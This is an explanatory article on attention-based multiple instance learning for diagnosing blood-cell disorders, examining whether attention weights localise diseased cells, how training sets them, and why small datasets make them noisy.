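# Attention weights as explanations in multiple instance learning with little training data

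## What attention pooling does in a bag classifier

Multiple instance learning trains a classifier using labels for groups of items, without labels for the individual items. Researchers call each group a bag and each item an instance. The method suits medicine, where a hospital usually records one diagnosis per patient, while a sample from that patient may hold hundreds of cells. Attention-based versions also compute a weight for every instance, and developers often present these weights as the reason for the classifier's decision.

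Hereditary anaemias such as sickle cell disease and spherocytosis change the shape of red blood cells, but often only 5–10% of a patient's cells look abnormal. Sadafi, Makhro and colleagues (2020), in *Attention based Multiple Instance Learning for Classification of Blood Cell Disorders*, trained a network on such blood samples. Each sample had 4 to 12 microscope images, with 12 to 45 cells per image. It had a single label, either healthy or one of four disorders, and no one had marked which cells were misshapen. For each new sample, the network produced one diagnosis and a weight for each cell.

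A doctor could want those weights to pick out the rare diagnostic cells, so that a specialist can go straight to them, and to make the decision transparent enough for someone to notice when it is wrong. *Explainable AI identifies diagnostic cells of genetic AML subtypes* (Hehr, Sadafi and colleagues, 2023) describes both aims for a similar leukaemia system, built from the blood smears of 189 people. The first aim requires finding the diseased cells in the patient's blood, while the second requires knowing what the classifier relied on, which may be something else entirely.

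### The standard assumption

A bag is a set of instances x_1, …, x_K. Each instance has a label y_k, which is 1 if the instance is positive (for example, a diseased cell) and 0 if it is not. Only the bag's label Y is known during training. Under the standard assumption, a bag is positive if and only if it contains at least one positive instance, so Y is the maximum of the y_k (Cheplygina, Sørensen and colleagues, 2017, *Label Stability in Multiple Instance Learning*).

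A healthy label therefore provides much more information about individual cells than a disease label does. If a sample of 300 cells is labeled healthy, all 300 are healthy, whereas a disease label means only that at least one is diseased, without showing which or how many.

Real blood fits the standard assumption imperfectly. *Anomaly-aware multiple instance learning for rare anemia disorder classification* (Kazeminia, Sadafi and colleagues, 2022) adopts it for the same family of anaemias but acknowledges that a few odd cells do not necessarily mean disease. Leukaemia fits it even less well, because doctors typically count cells to see whether immature blasts make up more than 20% of the white cells. *Multiple Instance Learning* (Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues, 2016) uses the name "collective assumption" for all problems in which more than one instance determines the bag's label. Its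 example is a traffic jam, where every car in the picture is relevant but no single car makes a jam. The standard assumption at least makes clear which instances deserve a high weight.

### Scoring instances or pooling embeddings

Bag classifiers have two basic designs. An instance-level network gives each cell a probability of being diseased, then combines these into one probability for the sample. An embedding-level network turns each cell into an embedding, a vector h_k that encodes the cell's appearance. It then merges the embeddings into one vector for the whole sample and classifies that vector.

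Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, describe a trade-off between instance-level and embedding-level networks. Instance-level networks score every cell, which a doctor would like to see. But their cell classifier never receives cell labels, so it may be badly trained, and its mistakes carry over into the diagnosis. Embedding-level networks tend to classify bags better, but with the usual ways of merging embeddings, they don't produce cell scores.

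Pooling, the merging step, must give the same result whatever order the cells come in. The two traditional choices are the maximum and the mean. Applied to cell scores, max pooling follows the standard assumption by giving the sample the score of its most diseased-looking cell. The result then depends on one cell, which can make training unstable, according to *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026). *Certainty Pooling for Multiple Instance Learning* (2020) points out that one healthy cell with a high score is also enough to get a healthy sample classified as positive. Applied to embeddings, max pooling takes the largest value in each position across all cells, so the result may not match any cell in the sample.

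Mean pooling has the opposite weakness. If 10 of 200 cells are sickle-shaped, they get 5% of the weight in the average, and the healthy majority can obscure them.

Attention pooling is a weighted average in which the network computes the weights from the embeddings. Ideally, it can behave like the mean when every cell matters and put nearly all the weight on one cell when only that cell matters.

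### The ABMIL model

The model that Ilse and colleagues proposed, usually called ABMIL, computes its weights in two steps and then takes the average:

e_k = w · tanh(V h_k)

a_k = exp(e_k) / Σ_j exp(e_j)

z = Σ_k a_k h_k

Here the network learns the matrix V and the vector w. The function tanh maps each entry of V h_k into the range from −1 to 1. The result e_k is the attention logit, a raw score that depends on cell k alone. The second line is the softmax function, which makes every score positive and divides it by the total for the bag, so that the attention weights a_k sum to 1. The vector z represents the whole bag. A gated variant multiplies tanh(V h_k), entry by entry, by a second learned term, sigmoid(U h_k), because tanh is almost linear for small inputs and might miss complex relations.

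In the original networks, one linear layer and a sigmoid turn z into a probability: P(Y = 1) = sigmoid(c·z + b), with c a learned vector and b a learned constant. Since z is a weighted average, the main term can be rewritten:

c·z = Σ_k a_k (c·h_k)

The class score of instance k, c·h_k, measures how strongly its embedding counts as evidence for the positive class. The instance contributes its attention weight times its class score to the decision, but an attention map shows only the weight.

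An invented bag of four cells, each with a two-number embedding, illustrates the whole calculation. To keep the arithmetic short, let V be the identity matrix (so V h_k = h_k), w = (3, −1), c = (2, −1) and b = −1.5.

| Cell | Embedding h_k | Logit e_k | Weight a_k | Class score c·h_k | Weight × class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, sickle-shaped | (2.0, 0.2) | 2.69 | 0.683 | 3.8 | 2.59 |
| 2, normal | (0.1, 1.0) | −0.46 | 0.029 | −0.8 | −0.02 |
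| 3, normal | (0.3, 0.8) | 0.21 | 0.057 | −0.2 | −0.01 |
| 4, healthy but odd-looking | (0.9, 0.6) | 1.61 | 0.231 | 1.2 | 0.28 |

For cell 1, the logit is 3 × tanh(2.0) − tanh(0.2) = 2.69. Its exponential is 14.8 and the four exponentials sum to 21.7, so dividing 14.8 by 21.7 gives a weight of 0.683. The bag vector is z = (1.59, 0.35). The last column sums to 2.84, and adding b gives 1.34, which the sigmoid maps to a probability of 0.79. The network classifies the sample as diseased, and the sickle cell has the highest weight.

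Plain averaging of the same four embeddings would give a score of 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 and a probability of 0.38, so the sample would pass as healthy. (The comparison is a little unfair to mean pooling, since a network trained with it would have learned other values of c and b.)

The softmax makes each weight relative to the others in the bag. The average weight is 0.25 in a bag of four and 0.002 in a bag of 500, so a weight of 0.01 is low in the first and high in the second. The weights also sum to 1 in a healthy sample, even though it has no diseased cells. Sadafi and colleagues saw the effect of this in their healthy controls, where the cells with the highest attention were the ones that looked slightly odd. A bright cell on an attention map has a high weight compared with the other cells in the sample, but it is not necessarily diseased.

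### The original claim about the weights

Ilse and colleagues had good reason to want weights that people could read. Citing earlier findings that instance-level methods often label individual instances badly and disagree with one another about them, they questioned using such models to interpret decisions. They claimed cautiously of their own model that high weights in a positive bag should ideally fall on the instances likely to be positive, and that the weights can serve as a proxy for the scores of an instance classifier. At the end of their experiments, they made the bolder claim that the weights can be used to create "a reliable heatmap".

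The evidence for either was a few pictures. In one, a bag of 13 handwritten digits counted as positive because it contained nines, and every nine received a high weight. In others, heatmaps of colon tissue broadly matched the patches that experts had marked as epithelial, the cell type that made an image positive. The paper's tables of results cover only how well the models classified whole bags, where ABMIL did particularly well with few training bags. The researchers could have tested the weights against instance labels, because they had built the digit bags themselves and the colon images came with 22,444 marked nuclei.

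The tissue heatmaps are weaker evidence than they look, for two reasons. First, the researchers rescaled the weights before drawing them, so that the lowest in each image became 0 and the highest became 1. Nearly uniform weights would therefore look as sharp as weights concentrated on a few patches. Second, on the breast cancer images, mean pooling of the embeddings reached an AUC of 0.796, compared with 0.775 for attention and 0.799 for gated attention. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive bag scores above a randomly chosen negative one.) Mean pooling gives every patch the same weight, so on that dataset a network could do about as well without singling out any patches.

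Later researchers mostly dropped the qualifier "ideally". *Weakly-Supervised Residual Evidential Learning for Multi-Instance Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) observes that work built on ABMIL has often treated attention weights as reliable estimators of instance labels. *ReaMIL* (2026) notes that interpretation in pathology still relies largely on attention heatmaps and displays of the highest-weighted patches.

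### Three questions in one

"Is the attention right?" can mean at least three things.

Localisation is how well the weights rank positive instances above negative ones. The usual measure is the instance AUC, the probability that a random positive instance gets more attention than a random negative one, with 0.5 as chance. Computing it requires instance labels. Stability is how little the weights change when the model is retrained or trained for longer, and it can be tested without them. Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the trained model used for its prediction, so it should be tested against the model, regardless of which cells are truly positive.

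The four-cell bag can fail on all three even when the diagnosis stays the same. Suppose a second training run ended with the same embeddings and the same c and b, but with weights of 0.30, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.65. The probability drops from 0.79 to 0.60, so the sample is still classified as diseased. But the odd-looking healthy cell now has the most attention, so the two runs disagree about the most important cell, and the instance AUC within the bag falls from 1 to 0.67. The new weights are also a poor guide to the model's decision, because the sickle cell adds 0.30 × 3.8 = 1.14 to the score and the odd-looking cell adds only 0.65 × 1.2 = 0.78.

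Trained models show the same gaps. They can classify bags well without locating the positive instances. Carbonneau and colleagues explain that, under the standard assumption, once a classifier has found one positive instance in a positive bag, its mistakes about the others do not affect the bag's predicted label. Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, found attention models that classified every bag correctly while ranking instances at close to chance. On a benchmark of lymph-node slides, Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-MIL*, measured a bag AUC of 99.9% for TransMIL, a more elaborate attention model, but its attention scored only 28.2% on a precision–recall measure of locating tumour patches. ABMIL had a slightly lower bag AUC, 98.7%, and a much higher localisation score, 93.2%.

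Stable region labels can also be wrong. Cheplygina and colleagues trained an older, attention-free type of classifier ten times on lung scans, each time on a random 80% of the training bags. All ten versions classified one patient's scan as diseased, but the regions they marked as diseased varied. They consistently marked one region that contained emphysema as healthy.

Faithfulness, meaning that an explanation reflects what the model's output actually depended on, is the property people most easily assume. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to a human. They argue that human judgement and human labels cannot test faithfulness, because both bring in ideas about what the model ought to have done. By this argument, Sadafi and colleagues were wrong to write that if the high-attention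 cells are known to matter for a disorder, this proves that the model "actually knows what is relevant". Such a match shows good localisation, but it does not show that the diagnosis depended on those cells. Researchers have long disputed whether attention can show this.

An experiment on brain scans suggests that the distinction matters in practice. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) describes a tumour classifier trained with an extra objective that keeps its heatmaps consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. The heatmaps were based on gradients, not attention weights. With the extra objective, the brightest point fell inside the tumour in 36% of cases, up from 27%. Of three faithfulness measures, one improved, one got worse and one did not change. Better localisation did not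 bring a matching gain in faithfulness, though the exact figures deserve little weight because the study covers only one dataset and one random seed.

A map that is faithful but localises the tumour poorly can be the most useful to a doctor. Earlier work on the same brain scans had shown that parts of the image outside the tumour are enough to predict its type, partly because of how the slices were selected. If a classifier relied on those parts, a faithful map would highlight them instead of the tumour. The map would score badly on localisation, but it would give the doctor a reason not to trust the diagnosis.

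## How training sets the attention weights

A classifier can come to rely on the wrong part of an image because it is trained only to predict bag labels. Nothing in training specifies which instances deserve weight, so the network learns its attention weights only through their effect on bag predictions. For a model with a linear bag classifier, a short formula gives the whole training signal for each attention logit.

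### The gradient on an attention logit

ABMIL trains by gradient descent. The network computes a probability p for a bag, a loss function measures how far p is from the label Y, and every parameter then takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with a parameter, and the step is the gradient times a chosen step size, with the sign reversed. The usual loss for a two-way label is cross-entropy:

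L = −Y log p − (1 − Y) log(1 − p)

It is close to zero when p is near the correct label and grows without limit as the network becomes confidently wrong.

Write s = c·z + b for the bag score, so that p = sigmoid(s). The gradient on the attention logit e_k is then a product of simple pieces. The loss changes with the bag score at the rate p − Y. The bag score changes with the weight a_j at the rate c·h_j, the class score of instance j. And because the softmax makes the weights sum to 1, raising e_k raises a_k at the rate a_k(1 − a_k) and lowers every other weight a_j at the rate a_j a_k. Multiplying these rates and adding up over the bag gives:

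∂L/∂e_k = (p − Y) · a_k · c·(h_k − z)

The factor p − Y is the error on the bag. It is negative for positive bags, positive for negative bags, and close to zero once the network's prediction is close to the label. The factor a_k is the instance's current attention weight. The last factor, c·(h_k − z), is the instance's class score minus the weighted average class score of the bag. Since gradient descent subtracts the gradient, training on a positive bag raises the attention logits of instances with above-average class scores and lowers the rest, while training on a negative bag does the reverse.

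Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the same rule for transformers, the networks behind large language models. Their version also covers more than two classes. With a nonlinear bag classifier, the local slope of the bag score with respect to z replaces c.

### One training step

Suppose a bag of three cells has class scores 2, 0 and −1, equal weights and b = 0. The average class score is 0.33, so p = 0.58. The table shows how one step of size 1 changes the logits, first for a positive bag and then for a negative one.

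| Cell | Class score | Logit change, positive bag | New weight | Logit change, negative bag | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased-looking | 2 | +0.23 | 0.41 | −0.32 | 0.23 |
| Neutral | 0 | −0.05 | 0.31 | +0.06 | 0.35 |
| Healthy-looking | −1 | −0.19 | 0.27 | +0.26 | 0.42 |

For the diseased-looking cell in a positive bag, the gradient is (0.58 − 1) × 0.333 × (2 − 0.33) = −0.23, so its logit rises by 0.23. With the new weights, the probability moves in the right direction for both bags, from 0.58 to 0.64 in the positive bag and from 0.58 to 0.51 in the negative one.

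In the negative bag, though, the healthiest-looking cell now has the most attention, because weight on it lowers the bag score. The theory of attention pooling in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) includes this effect. It codes the labels as +1 and −1 and ranks each instance by its label times its class score, so the best instance in a negative bag is the one with the lowest class score.

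The same attention network has to serve both positive and negative bags, which makes it harder to read an attention map as a map of disease. Training on negative bags usefully lowers the weight of diseased-looking cells in healthy samples, since these are false alarms. It also raises the weight of very healthy-looking cells, which is less welcome, although diseased samples contain such cells too, and training on those samples lowers the cells' logits again. The net effect depends partly on how many bags of each class there are. Odd-looking cells stood out in Sadafi and colleagues' healthy samples, which suggests that the diseased samples had the stronger effect on attention there.

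### What the signal cannot correct

The formula contains no instance label, so a healthy cell and a diseased cell with equal weights and a class score of 2 get the same push. *Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (2026) argues that a high attention score on a pathology slide is therefore not statistical evidence that a patch differs from normal tissue, because training optimises the attention network only for bag classification.

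The factor a_k also makes misplaced attention hard to correct. Suppose that the three-cell bag is now positive, and that the neutral cell has a weight of 0.98 while the other two have 0.01 each. The predicted probability is 0.50, which favors neither label, even though the bag contains a diseased-looking cell. Yet that cell's logit rises by only 0.01, compared with 0.23 when the weights were equal. The neutral cell's logit also barely changes, because the cell makes up nearly all of the average and its distance from the average is therefore close to zero.

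When p reaches 0.99 for a positive bag, the error factor has shrunk to −0.01, about a fortieth of its size in the worked step. After that, the attention weights barely change, whether or not they favour the diseased cells.

So far we have treated each logit as a number that training can adjust independently. In the real network, the logits come from shared parameters, e_k = w · tanh(V h_k). A training step changes w in proportion to the sum of tanh(V h_k) over all instances, each multiplied by the negative gradient of the loss with respect to that instance's logit. Raising the logit of one sickle cell therefore raises the logits of similar cells in every other bag. This is why attention can work on new patients, and it can also raise the weight of a cell that has too little if similar cells elsewhere are gaining weight. It also spreads errors, because wrongly raising one cell's logit raises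 the logits of similar cells too.

The embeddings may also change during training. Through the average z, the gradient on an embedding is (p − Y) · a_k · c, so in a positive bag each embedding gains class score in proportion to its weight. A cell with a weight of 0.6 gains three times as fast as one with 0.2, and the higher class score then raises its attention logit further. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as a positive feedback loop, and add that attention often settles early in training while the content it selects keeps adapting to it. Their simulations used artificial sequences, not medical images, and many pathology models keep the image encoder frozen, which weakens the loop. Even so, chance differences in the early weights can persist because the rest of the network adjusts to them.

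### Where the class scores come from

Attention follows the class scores, so it matters a great deal how the network learns the right scores without instance labels. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2025) explains this for a text classifier with almost the same structure as ABMIL. The classifier's instances are tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has its own trainable embedding.

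At the start of training, p is about one half and the weights are nearly equal. Substituting these values into the embedding gradient shows that the first step moves each token's embedding along the classifier's direction by an amount proportional to the token's signed frequency. The signed frequency is the token's count in positive texts minus its count in negative texts, divided by the total number of tokens.

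The same count works for an imagined blood dataset of 100 diseased and 100 healthy samples, each with 200 cells. The samples are labelled but the cells are not, and every diseased sample contains 10 sickle cells. Sickle cells occur 1,000 times in diseased samples and never in healthy ones, so their signed frequency among the 40,000 cells is +0.025. Ordinary cells occur 19,000 times in diseased samples and 20,000 times in healthy ones, so their signed frequency is −0.025. If the ordinary cells come in five equally common varieties, the signed frequency of each variety is only −0.005. After one training step, the sickle cells already stand out.

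This explains why attention so often lands on the right cells. But the count measures only association with the bag label. If a staining fault marked 10 healthy cells in every diseased sample, those cells would also score +0.025, and the bag labels would provide no basis for distinguishing them from sickle cells.

Wu and colleagues then freeze the embeddings after that first step and train the attention until it converges. Their guarantee assumes that each text contains exactly one token exclusive to its class and that every other token is equally frequent in positive and negative texts. Under these assumptions, if training settles into a fixed direction, the attention selects all the exclusive tokens, but it may also select some irrelevant ones unless a further condition holds. Blood samples fit these assumptions poorly. A healthy sample contains no type of cell that diseased samples lack,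 a diseased sample usually contains several diseased cells, and the irrelevant cells in a real dataset are very unlikely to be exactly balanced between the two classes.

### Different weights, identical predictions

Even a perfect fit to the bag labels leaves the weights open. Suppose each embedding is a single number, 1 for a sickle cell and 0 for a normal cell. Every diseased sample has one sickle cell and three normal ones, every healthy sample has four normal cells, and b = −5. These three models all fit the data:

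| Attention | Weight of the sickle cell | Weight of each normal cell beside it | c | Score, diseased sample | Score, healthy sample | Instance AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 40 | +5 | −5 | 0.5 |
| Sharp | 0.97 | 0.01 | 10.3 | +5 | −5 | 1 |
| Inverted | 0.10 | 0.30 | 100 | +5 | −5 | 0 |

All three models give every diseased sample a probability of 0.993 and every healthy sample 0.007. Their losses are equal and would stay equal even with a million more bags of the same kind. The classifier compensates for poor attention with a larger c. The inverted model would diagnose a diseased sample correctly and confidently, but its attention map would show the sickle cell as the least important cell in the sample.

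Gradient descent distinguishes only weakly between the models. In each, it still pushes the sickle cell's logit upwards in diseased samples, but the error factor has shrunk to 0.007. Weight decay, a common penalty on large parameters, would favour the sharp model's smaller c, but it also penalises the large attention parameters needed to make the weights sharp. The result depends on the starting point, the penalty and when training stops, none of which is related to which cells are diseased.

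Longer training can make attention sharper without directing it to the right instance. Tarzanagh and colleagues analyse the limit of endless training with a fixed classifier. Under certain conditions on the class scores, the attention parameters grow without bound and the softmax approaches selecting a single instance per bag. If there is only one training bag and all instances but the best-scoring one have tied scores, the softmax selects the best-scoring instance. With several bags, gradient descent can instead settle on instances that score higher only than their closest competitors in the embedding space, and the starting point influences which ones.

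Real models stop far short of that limit. *A deep learning framework for efficient pathology image analysis* (2025) reports in its supplement that, in the median case across patients and tasks, half of ABMIL's attention fell on the most-attended 44.1% of a patient's image tiles. With perfectly uniform weights, the figure would be 50%. It was 42.0% for the gated variant and only 8.4% for CHIEF, a pathology foundation model. Ilse and colleagues had asked whether their attention mechanism might learn the mean, and on these slides it came close. The figures show that bag labels often exert little pressure to concentrate the weights. They do not show poor localisation, because nearly uniform weights can still rank the tiles correctly.

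### Pooling scores instead of embeddings

The pressure is stronger if the network turns each instance into a probability before averaging. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *SMMILe enables accurate spatial quantification in digital pathology using multiple-instance learning*, compare the two arrangements. Write s_k = c·h_k + b for an instance's class score with the constant included. Then:

Embedding pooling: p = sigmoid(Σ_k a_k s_k)

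Score pooling: p = Σ_k a_k sigmoid(s_k)

The first line is ABMIL, with the bag score split into one contribution per instance. The paper's opening theorem gives this split, which leaves the position of the sigmoid as the only difference between the two designs. The paper therefore attributes misleading attention maps to the sigmoid and rejects an earlier explanation, which blamed conflicts or interactions between instances at the classification stage.

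The position of the sigmoid affects how much attention neutral cells can hold when the bag's probability is high. Under score pooling, each instance contributes a probability of at most 1. If neutral cells, at 0.5 each, hold a share q of the attention, the bag's probability cannot exceed 1 − q/2, so it can reach 0.95 only if they hold at most 10% of the attention. Embedding pooling has no such limit, so one cell with a score of 10 and a weight of 0.3 can bring the bag to 0.95 even with the other 70% of the attention spread over neutral cells.

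In a positive bag with p = 0.99, a gradient step of size 1 lowers the logit of a neutral cell by 0.046 times the cell's weight under embedding pooling. Under score pooling, it lowers the logit by 0.49 times the weight, about eleven times as much. Score pooling therefore continues to reduce the weight on neutral cells long after the network has learned to classify the bag.

Gao and colleagues put the difference into a theorem about the ratio of the two weights that an instance would receive:

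a_k (embedding pooling) / a_k (score pooling) = [sigmoid(s) − sigmoid(s_k)] / [sigmoid′(s) · (s − s_k)]

Here sigmoid′(s) is the slope of the sigmoid at the bag score. In a bag with s = 2 (a probability of 0.88), an instance with a score of 4 gets 0.48 times as much attention from embedding pooling as from score pooling, while a neutral instance with a score of 0 gets 1.8 times as much. Score pooling therefore gives a more skewed attention map, with more weight on the highest-scoring instances and less on the neutral ones.

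The theorem assumes that the two models share an encoder and a classifier, agree on the probability of every bag, and have equal gradients on their attention parameters. Ordinary training does not enforce equal gradients, so the formula is better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size.

A synthetic experiment showed a difference in the same direction between score pooling and embedding pooling. Both designs were trained on instances from three Gaussian distributions, two of them informative about the bag's category and one uninformative. Score pooling mostly gave the uninformative instances weights below 0.002, while embedding pooling often gave them more than 0.01. The most informative instances often got twice as much weight under score pooling as under embedding pooling.

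Once a single obviously diseased cell has nearly all the weight and a probability near 1, the loss is close to zero, so training does little to make the network find the other diseased cells. Gao and colleagues call this the key limitation of score pooling, because the map misses much of the relevant tissue, although it contains fewer false alarms. Such a map may suit a doctor who wants one clear example of a diseased cell, but the missing tissue is a serious fault if the map is meant to show how far a tumour extends.

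### When bag labels can teach instance labels

Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, address the more general question of whether any amount of bag-labelled data would be enough to learn the instance labels. They use the theory of probably approximately correct learning, in which an algorithm can learn a task if, given enough training data, it has a high probability of getting within a small margin of its best achievable error rate, whatever distribution the data come from. They assume that the algorithm can learn bag labels in this sense and ask when it can also learn instance labels.

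Their main condition is that the prediction for an instance must depend only on that instance. ABMIL fails this test because a cell's attention weight depends on the other cells in its bag. Score pooling with attention, which they call conjunctive pooling, passes because each instance gets its own prediction before the weights are applied. Plain averaging of instance predictions passes only when the instances in a bag are statistically independent.

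Their experiment on synthetic bags of handwritten digits also supports this. ABMIL had an AUC of 0.95 for bags and 0.73 for instances, while conjunctive pooling had 0.95 for both. TransMIL, a more elaborate attention model than ABMIL, had the highest AUC for bags (0.96) but the lowest for instances (0.54).

The theory is less solid than the experiment. Failing the test means only that ABMIL has no guarantee across all possible data, so it may still locate instances well on a particular dataset. The proof that conjunctive pooling succeeds also has a weak step. The constants in one of its inequalities should limit how much each instance can affect the total, but the proof treats them as average errors that training reduces to roughly zero.

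Whether attention pooling passes or fails also depends on which of the network's numbers counts as the instance prediction, since ABMIL with a linear classifier can equally be written as an average of separate instance scores. The attention weight a_k depends on the whole bag, but the class score c·h_k and the raw logit e_k depend only on the instance. In *LadderMIL*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) use this by training the attention network directly as an instance classifier, assigning the bag's label to the 5–20% of instances with the most attention.

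Meeting the condition would still not be enough if two explanations fit the training data equally well. For example, the staining fault described earlier marks some healthy cells in every diseased sample but none in healthy samples. A model that labels the stained cells positive and the sickle cells negative predicts every bag label correctly, and so does a model that does the opposite. Changing the pooling or adding more such bags cannot show which model is right. Under the standard assumption, a single healthy sample with stained cells would rule out the first model, because every cell in that sample must be negative.

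## Why few training bags make the weights noisy

A single healthy sample with stained cells can show that an explanation is false, but a small training set may not contain such a sample. When there are few bags, some traits of healthy cells match the labels in every training sample by chance. The attention network can then learn to give cells with those traits more weight.

### Noisy attention in a blood-cell study

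Kazeminia and colleagues wrote in their 2022 work on hereditary anaemias that attention cannot identify the relevant cells correctly when there are only a few training samples. Many diseased cells get low attention, and attention over the healthy cells is uneven. A good map of a diseased sample would have high weights on the diseased cells and uniformly low weights on the others.

Their dataset had 3,630 microscope images, which the researchers grouped into 521 image sets. But the images came from only 71 people, some of them photographed at several times and under different treatments.

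| Class | People | Image sets |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 33 | 181 |
| Sickle cell disease | 13 | 170 |
| Hereditary spherocytosis | 13 | 89 |
| Hereditary xerocytosis | 9 | 56 |
| Thalassaemia | 3 | 25 |

The evidence for noisy attention is thin. The claim appears in the paper's introduction, without a citation or measurement, as the motivation for a new pooling method that also scores how far each cell lies from healthy ones. The results include one example image per class, with each cell's box coloured by its score. In the sickle cell example, attention missed irregular, elongated cells that the new score picked out. The results also include histograms of the scores of all test cells, which cluster around zero. We can learn little from this clustering, because if the weights in a bag sum to 1, as in ABMIL, most will be near zero whether or not attention is on the right cells.

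Kazeminia and colleagues did not report an instance AUC or train on datasets of different sizes, so their study doesn't show how attention quality changes with the number of bags. The plain attention model still classified about 75% of cases correctly. The claim that few training bags make the weights noisy is plausible anyway, and simple arithmetic shows why.

### How often irrelevant traits match the labels

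Suppose a researcher records 512 yes/no traits of each blood sample, such as whether it contains a folded cell. None of the traits is related to the disease, and each is present in a given sample with probability 1/2.

Take five diseased and five healthy samples. The probability that a trait is present in all five diseased samples and absent from all five healthy ones is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. The reverse pattern is equally likely and separates the classes just as well, so each trait has a 1 in 512 chance of separating them perfectly. Among 512 traits, the expected number that do so is exactly 1. In general, with F traits and N bags:

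expected number of perfect matches = F × 2 × (1/2)^N

With ten diseased and ten healthy samples, this falls to 0.001.

A trait can mislead the network without matching every label, so the table also gives the number of traits that match at least 80% of the labels, again in either direction.

| Training bags, half of them positive | Expected perfect matches | Expected matches of at least 80% |
|---|---|---|
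| 10 | 1 | 56 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 6 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.0000006 |

The figure of 512 is realistic because the tissue networks of Ilse and colleagues represented each patch by 512 numbers. Those numbers are not independent yes/no traits. Correlations between them reduce the number of separate candidates, but a network can increase it by combining them into new traits. The exact number matters little, because one additional bag offsets a doubling of the traits to 1,024.

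The traits most likely to mislead the network are carried by rare cells. In samples of 200 cells, a trait found on only 0.35% of cells turns up in about half of the samples. A real disease also appears as a few odd cells in each diseased sample, so the network cannot easily distinguish such a trait from a sign of disease.

Adding training bags removes only the correlations that arise by chance. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Attention-Challenging Multiple Instance Learning for Whole Slide Image Classification*, point out that pathology datasets often have only a few hundred slides, and that differences in tissue preparation, staining and scanning lead models to learn spurious correlations. As with the staining fault described earlier, more slides with the same bias would not remove these correlations.

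### From a coincidence to a high weight

At the first training step, a cell type's class score depends on its signed frequency, the measure of association with the bag label described earlier. For example, suppose a training set has ten samples of 200 cells each, five diseased and five healthy. Each unusual cell type below accounts for ten cells in every sample that contains it.

- Sickle cells occur in all five diseased samples and no healthy ones, so their signed frequency is 50/2,000 = +0.025.
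- Folded cells are healthy, but by chance they occur in four diseased samples and one healthy one. Their signed frequency is (40 − 10)/2,000 = +0.015.
- A rarer diseased shape occurs in only one of the five patients, so its signed frequency is 10/2,000 = +0.005.

The folded cells are three times as strongly associated with disease as the rarer diseased shape is. Among 512 irrelevant traits, about 28 would by chance be associated with disease at least as strongly as the folded cells, so this example is not unusually unlucky.

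Attention then follows the class scores. Suppose training ends with logits and class scores in the same proportions as these signed frequencies, and with b = −5. A new patient has all of the cell types:

| Cell type | Number of cells | Logit | Class score | Weight of each cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, sickle-shaped | 5 | 4 | 10 | 0.095 |
| Diseased, rarer shape | 5 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.004 |
| Healthy, folded | 10 | 2.4 | 6 | 0.019 |
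| Healthy, ordinary | 180 | 0 | 0 | 0.002 |

The bag score is 5.94 − 5 = 0.94, which gives a probability of 0.72, so the network correctly classifies the patient as diseased. It would also correctly classify a healthy person with ten folded cells and 190 ordinary ones, giving a probability of only 0.06. Yet the attention map has both faults that Kazeminia and colleagues described. Half of the diseased cells get low weights, each about a fifth of the weight on a folded cell. Attention is also uneven among the healthy cells, where a folded cell gets 11 times as much as an ordinary one.

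More samples would correct this by weakening the coincidences. With N samples, the typical strength of an irrelevant trait (its standard deviation) is 1/√N relative to the sickle cells. That is 32% with 10 samples, 22% with 20 and 7% with 200. If one patient in five has the rarer diseased shape, its strength stays at about 20% however many samples there are, so it exceeds typical noise only above about 25 samples. Shapes that occur in fewer patients need many more.

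Having few training bags can also make the embeddings worse. Kazeminia, Marr and Rieck (2023), in *Topological Inductive Bias fosters Multiple Instance Learning in Data-Scarce Scenarios*, argue that scarce data keep a network from learning good representations of cells, and that attention pooling may be unreliable because it does not improve all the representations equally. The gradient formula supports this, because the training signal for an embedding is proportional to its attention weight. The encoder therefore learns little from diseased cells that get little attention early in training. A frozen encoder avoids this problem, which only affects encoders trained on the bag labels, but it does not prevent the chance coincidences.

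### Counting patients, not images

The (1/2)^N calculation assumes that the bags are drawn independently. Two blood samples from the same person are not independent, because they may share a harmless quirk of that person's cells.

Suppose five diseased and five healthy people each provide 50 bags, making 500 in total. If every trait appears in either all of a person's bags or none of them, the expected number of perfect matches among 512 traits is still 1, as it was with ten bags, so the additional 490 bags do not rule out any coincidental matches.

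Most traits fall somewhere between fixed in a person and freshly drawn for every bag. Statisticians use a standard formula for such grouped data:

effective sample size = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of bags, m is the number of bags per person, and ρ is the correlation of the trait between two bags from one person. The blood-cell study has 521 image sets, about 7.3 per person. If they were spread evenly across people, the effective sample size would be 521 for ρ = 0, 125 for ρ = 0.5 and 71 for ρ = 1. Because ρ differs between traits, no single effective sample size applies to the whole dataset, and the number of people is the safe figure to quote.

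Papers often quote the number of samples rather than the smaller number of patients. Kazeminia, Marr and Rieck describe their anaemia data as having 17–120 samples per class. These figures match two-thirds of the 25 thalassaemia image sets and two-thirds of the 181 healthy ones, the share left for training in threefold cross-validation. The 17 samples come from at most three patients.

A network could learn such a class by memorising the people in it. If each of 512 traits occurs on average in one person in 71, a given thalassaemia patient can be expected to have 2.7 traits that nobody else has. Three traits, one for each patient, would then be enough to recognise the whole class. The 2022 study does not mention whether all images of a person stayed in the same fold. If a person's images were split across folds, a network that recognised people would also do well on the test images.

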